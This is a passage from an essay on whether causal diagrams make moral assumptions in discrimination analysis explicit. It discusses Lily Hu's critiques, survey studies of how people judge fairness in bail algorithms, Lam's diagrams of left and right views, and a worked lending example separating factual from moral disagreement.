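Sometimes the best response is to collect the missing fact. Surveying church members on whether they joined before or after moving to their district could settle the direction of the disputed arrow, and would probably take less time than arguing about how to average the two diagrams.

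## Do causal diagrams make moral assumptions explicit?

Asking church members when they joined could settle which way an arrow points, but not whether the lender should be held responsible for what landlords did. Supporters of causal diagrams claim only that drawing one forces people to state their assumptions, so that others can object. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the choices behind automated decisions, says that causal language "can make value judgments more explicit".

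### What the author of a diagram commits to

Suppose a consultant reports that women at a firm earn 2% less than men after adjusting for occupation, hours and experience. A regression table would list a coefficient for each of these variables, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the consultant thinks women choose the lower-paid occupations, thinks the firm steers women into them, or included occupation because an earlier study did.

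To draw a diagram of the same five variables, the consultant has to decide whether to draw an arrow between each of the ten pairs, and in which direction. If the diagram includes sex → occupation → pay, anyone can ask why the consultant left that path out of the 2% by adjusting for occupation. If it has no arrow from sex to experience, a woman who lost two years of experience to parental leave can say this is wrong.

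*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) interprets unfairness in a data set as the presence of an unfair causal path, so a person who alleges unfairness has to identify the path. The paper leaves aside the difficulty of choosing a reasonable diagram, but warns that people could misuse the method if they ignore that difficulty.

These benefits depend on a person drawing the diagram. When an algorithm leaves out an arrow from race to income, nobody has claimed that race doesn't affect income, so there is nobody to ask for a reason.

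### A moral dispute that looks like an empirical one

Lily Hu partly agrees. In her 2020 essay for Phenomenal World, she concentrates on causal diagrams because she finds them the most transparent form of causal inference. Each mediator in a diagram shows something that the diagram's author regards as separate from race. She objects that people then define discrimination as the direct effect of race. This turns an argument about how employers or police ought to treat people into an argument about measuring effects, which seems like a question for statisticians.

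Her main example is a 2018 report on American policing from the National Academy of Sciences. It found many studies of racial disparities but little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". It imagines an officer who questions a Black pedestrian but not a white one, and says that the officer's behaviour alone can't show bias. Perhaps the Black pedestrian seemed nervous and the white one calm. An analyst could draw this as:

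race → nervousness → stop

race → stop

Comparing equally nervous people leaves only the direct effect of race. But a man may be nervous because the police have stopped him before, and an officer may see nervousness in a Black man whose manner would seem calm in a white man. Hu argues that giving the officer's perception of suspicious behaviour its own node amounts to asserting that it is separate from the perception of race. Whether the police should stop people for seeming nervous is a moral question, but here it appears as a decision to adjust for nervousness.

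This is a fair warning about how people use the results, but a weaker objection to drawing the diagram. A table of stop rates "adjusted for suspicious behaviour" would contain the same judgement but make it harder for a critic to identify than a diagram does, where Hu can criticise a specific node.

### Do people choose labels to fit the verdict?

In a 2019 essay for Phenomenal World, Hu also argues that labelling paths is circular. Suppose we label some paths unfair and calculate what a fair decision would be. If we like the result, the labels seem right, but only because they reproduce a judgement we had already made. If we don't like it, we change the labels. Hu therefore wonders what causal reasoning adds. One of her examples is Stuyvesant, a selective public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students. She thinks people will decide the question of fairness from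 their views on the purpose of elite public schools and on racial balance in them, without a diagram.

It can be reasonable to change a principle after seeing what it implies. Someone who believes in keeping every promise will probably make an exception after considering a promise to help with a robbery. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of such adjustments "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together. The process is circular only if the person always changes the principle and never the judgement.

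Labelling paths as fair or unfair can constrain judgements if the labels have to hold across many cases. Suppose a diagram has two disputed paths, which can be labelled in four ways. Someone who has decided whether each of five employers discriminates holds one of 32 possible sets of verdicts, and the four labellings can produce at most four of those sets. If no labelling matches the person's verdicts, they have to give up a verdict or explain why one employer is different. For example, someone who excuses a firm for promoting few women because women work shorter hours can't condemn another that promotes few Muslims for the same reason, unless the cases differ in some relevant way.

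Adding nodes to a diagram makes it easier to fit the labels to verdicts already reached. Five disputed paths can be labelled fair or unfair in 32 ways, which might be enough to match any verdicts on five employers. Someone might split "hours" into time lost to childcare and time lost to golf because the distinction matters morally, or only to keep a verdict they had already reached. One way to tell which is to apply the labels to a sixth employer before forming an opinion of it.

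Causal reasoning adds something when outcomes are the same but verdicts differ. The firm that threw away women's applications and the firm that required a lorry licence had the same hiring rates, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the outcomes alone.

Hu's argument is more convincing for Stuyvesant and for racial gaps in health, where many people would call the gap unjust whatever produced it. It is harder to accept her claim that the health Black Americans would have had in a counterfactual world is irrelevant to what can be done about the gap. In the hospital example, a minister who wanted to close the 20-point gap in treatment would need to know that 9 of the points came from income and insurance.

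### Where values enter

Hu says that how we draw the relationships between age, race and neighbourhood depends partly on moral judgements about how a decision should use them. This is true of the choice of variables but not of the arrows, which represent factual claims. Whether landlords' refusals affect where Black tenants live doesn't depend on whether landlords ought to refuse them, so someone who adds or deletes an arrow from refusals to neighbourhood to suit a moral view may get the facts about the city wrong.

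Values enter an analysis through several other choices:

| Choice | Example | What the drawing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Study who gets a loan, or what interest they pay | The chosen outcome, but not the alternatives |
| Nodes | Give nervousness its own node, or leave it out | The nodes, but not why the author stopped there |
| Path labels | Accept shorter hours as a reason for lower pay | Nothing, unless somebody marks the paths |
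| Reference group | Start from men's jobs or women's jobs | Nothing |
| What follows | Compensate people, change a rule or do nothing | Nothing |

The choice of outcome can leave a complaint of discrimination out of a causal diagram entirely. If a bank lends to men and women equally often but charges women more interest, a diagram that ends with the loan decision will not show the difference in interest.

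In the salary example, the direct effect of being a woman could be either +€200 or +€150, depending on the reference group, even though the causal diagram is the same.

An analyst can also label a path without noticing. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* points out that the causal definitions of fairness it reviews cover only paths that follow the arrows out of race. They therefore permit "back-door" paths, which start with an arrow pointing into race, such as this one:

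race ← parents' race → family wealth → hiring

Definitions of health disparities include what these paths contribute, so an analyst who adopts one of the causal definitions has accepted the path through family wealth as part of the disparity, even if nobody discussed it.

Words next to the diagram, such as those on a Causal Card, can supply some of what is missing.

### Do people disagree about facts or about morality?

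If the arrows are factual and the labels are moral, which do people usually disagree about? Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants rated how fair it would be to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. They also rated each kind on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, whether the defendant could choose to change it, whether it could cause a breach of bail, and whether belonging to a legally protected group could cause it.

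Among the 196 participants recruited from an online work platform, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges. They were divided over personality, which 46% considered fair to use and 44% unfair. Most (64%) thought it unfair to use the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood, while 30% thought it fair. Participants agreed least about the features' causal properties, especially the two connected with discrimination. One of these, whether belonging to a protected group could cause the feature, is close to asking whether a causal diagram should have an arrow from the protected attribute to that feature. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people would find it hard to agree on a single causal diagram.

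They then trained one statistical model to predict whether a person would call a feature fair from that person's ratings of its eight properties. It was right 88% of the time for the online workers and 87% for the other 380 participants, who were demographically closer to the US population. One model could do this only if most people judged fairness from the properties in a similar way. The researchers therefore attributed much of the disagreement about fairness to how people assessed the properties, and hoped that better data could reduce it.

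This is encouraging, but we learn little from it about discrimination. The two properties connected with discrimination were whether group membership could cause the feature and whether using the feature could harm protected groups. Only these two of the eight had no significant relationship with the fairness ratings once the model included the others. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by about 2.5, and whether something is relevant to a bail decision isn't a purely factual question.

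People may also have done what Hu describes and rated the properties to fit a verdict they already held. The researchers partly checked for this by asking a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness. That group's answers had almost the same distribution, so the fairness questions hadn't shifted the ratings much. But people can form a view about fairness without being asked about it.

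Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, repeated the survey for bail and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties predicted 83% of the judgements about bail and 88% of those about loans. A model trained on judgements about one kind of decision also predicted about 80% of the judgements about the others. However, in both this survey and the 2018 data, relevance alone usually predicted the judgements at least as well as any combination of the other seven properties.

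Albach suspected that some people had taken "relevant" to mean "fair", in which case the model was partly predicting people's verdicts from those same verdicts. A new survey therefore asked 585 people whether each feature would make decisions more accurate, instead of whether it was relevant. The model's predictions became worse for every kind of decision except hospital care, which supports the suspicion. But perceived accuracy was still the best single predictor in most cases, so a factual belief does seem to matter. That belief is about what predicts the outcome and doesn't require an opinion about causes, since a postcode can predict default without causing it.

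Political views have a modest effect on these judgements. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight features that a bail algorithm might use. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points out of seven with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, or about one point between the extremes. But people across the spectrum ranked the features in nearly the same order.

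Labelling paths as either fair or unfair can make such a difference look larger. Suppose a liberal gives previous offences a 5 and juvenile offences a 3.5, while a conservative gives them a 6 and a 4.5. If anything above 4 counts as fair, the conservative will label the path through juvenile offences fair and the liberal will label it unfair, even though both rate previous offences as fairer than juvenile offences.

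### Political views as diagrams

Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, turns the views of the American left and right into causal diagrams. For loans, they all start from these arrows:

race → creditworthiness → credit record → loan decision → default

creditworthiness → default

In Lam's account, people on the right tend to attribute group differences to people's own behaviour, so they regard the credit record as unbiased and want the lender to ignore race. People on the left tend to attribute the differences to outside circumstances, including past discrimination. They colour the arrow from race to creditworthiness red, for bias, along with everything it affects, and add an arrow from race to the loan decision to correct for that bias. For each policy, the two sides draw the same arrows but colour them differently, and the left calls ignoring race "covert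 discrimination" while the right calls the correction "reverse discrimination".

Lam's colours show that a plain diagram can leave out the main thing people disagree about. But a red arrow can mean that discrimination caused a difference, which is a factual claim, or that the lender shouldn't rely on that difference, which is a moral one. Many people believe both that past discrimination made Black applicants less creditworthy on average and that a bank may still refuse anyone who is unlikely to repay. To represent this view, Lam's scheme would need one mark for where a difference came from and another for whether the lender may use it.

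The same ambiguity affects Lam's calculations. Lam defines a decision as fair if the total effect of race on it is zero. When the lender ignores race, the effect through the credit record counts as zero on the right's view and negative on the left's, although the lending is the same. Lam is open about this, calling these "normative effects" and treating actual effects separately. Still, readers may think that an effect reported as zero was measured. It would be clearer to say that both sides accept the size of the gap and that one of them doesn't consider it unfair.

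Lam also wants to show how lending affects later lending. People who get loans can build wealth and better credit records, which help them get more loans. A DAG can't contain loops, but it could represent this process by giving each year its own nodes. Lam instead uses diagrams that allow loops. One of them represents the argument that affirmative action draws attention away from improving creditworthiness. Lam concludes that affirmative action should be temporary at most, because over the long term the gap would close if lenders ignored race and persist if they didn't.

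The loops don't establish this, since they mark each effect only as positive or negative. Whether opposing effects cancel out depends on their sizes, which Lam doesn't estimate. Readers can see what is missing because Lam drew the loops, which is the kind of benefit supporters of diagrams have in mind.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people who disagree about discrimination may disagree about causes, about how much detail to draw, about what the category is, or about which paths are legitimate. We can usually tell these apart by asking the following questions in order:

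| Question | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Would they predict different results if somebody changed something? | Causes, if yes |
| Do they agree once all their nodes are in one diagram? | Detail, if yes |
| Does one of them deny that the factor is separate from race or sex? | The category, if yes |
| Do they still reach different verdicts? | Which paths are legitimate |

Suppose the lender's files record race instead of church membership, with the same figures as before. The lender favours applicants from the north of the city over those from the south, whatever their race, and so approves 49% of Black applicants and 64% of white applicants. Everyone agrees that Black applicants are less likely to live in the north because landlords there turn Black tenants away. A critic accuses the lender of discrimination, and the lender denies it.

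**Causes.** The lender says that houses in the south often flood, so borrowers who get into difficulty can't sell them. The critic expects people in the south to repay as often as people with the same income in the north. They therefore disagree about how often the people the lender now refuses would repay, and the lender could test this by approving a random sample of them. Suppose 6% of the borrowers in the south then default, compared with 4% of similar borrowers in the north. The critic accepts this result but still objects to the policy.

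The lender reports that the direct effect of race is zero, while the critic reports 15 percentage points. The figures differ because the critic's diagram has no node for district, much like the simpler of Hu's two wage diagrams, and not because the two disagree about the facts. Once the critic adds the node, both find a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 15 points. That would settle the argument if the critic had objected only to the lender's figure of zero.

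The critic may refuse to call the 15 points indirect. Hu (2022), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. She argues that we can't answer this by sorting the causal effects of race, and need a theory of how society constructs race. A critic who took this view might say that, in a city where landlords have separated people by race, being confined to the south is part of what it is to be Black, so a lender that goes by district is going by race. Neither new default figures nor another node in the diagram would change this critic's mind. The lender would have to argue that race and district are separate enough for one to affect the other.

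A different critic accepts that race and district are separate, but thinks the lender shouldn't disadvantage Black applicants because of segregation that landlords imposed on them. The lender replies that it didn't create the segregation and that the extra defaults are real. They agree about the default rates, the diagram and what race is, so their remaining disagreement is a moral one about whether the path from race through district to the loan is legitimate.

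Even then, people can object to the same path for different reasons. Albach notes that a lender can be right about a neighbourhood's average risk and still be unfair to residents whose income or credit history would have shown they were a good risk. In the south, 94 of every 100 borrowers in the trial repaid. White and Black residents alike could complain of this unfairness, and the lender could address it by assessing each applicant individually. Individual assessment might not satisfy the critic who objects to passing on the effects of segregation, because where people could live may also have affected their incomes and credit histories.
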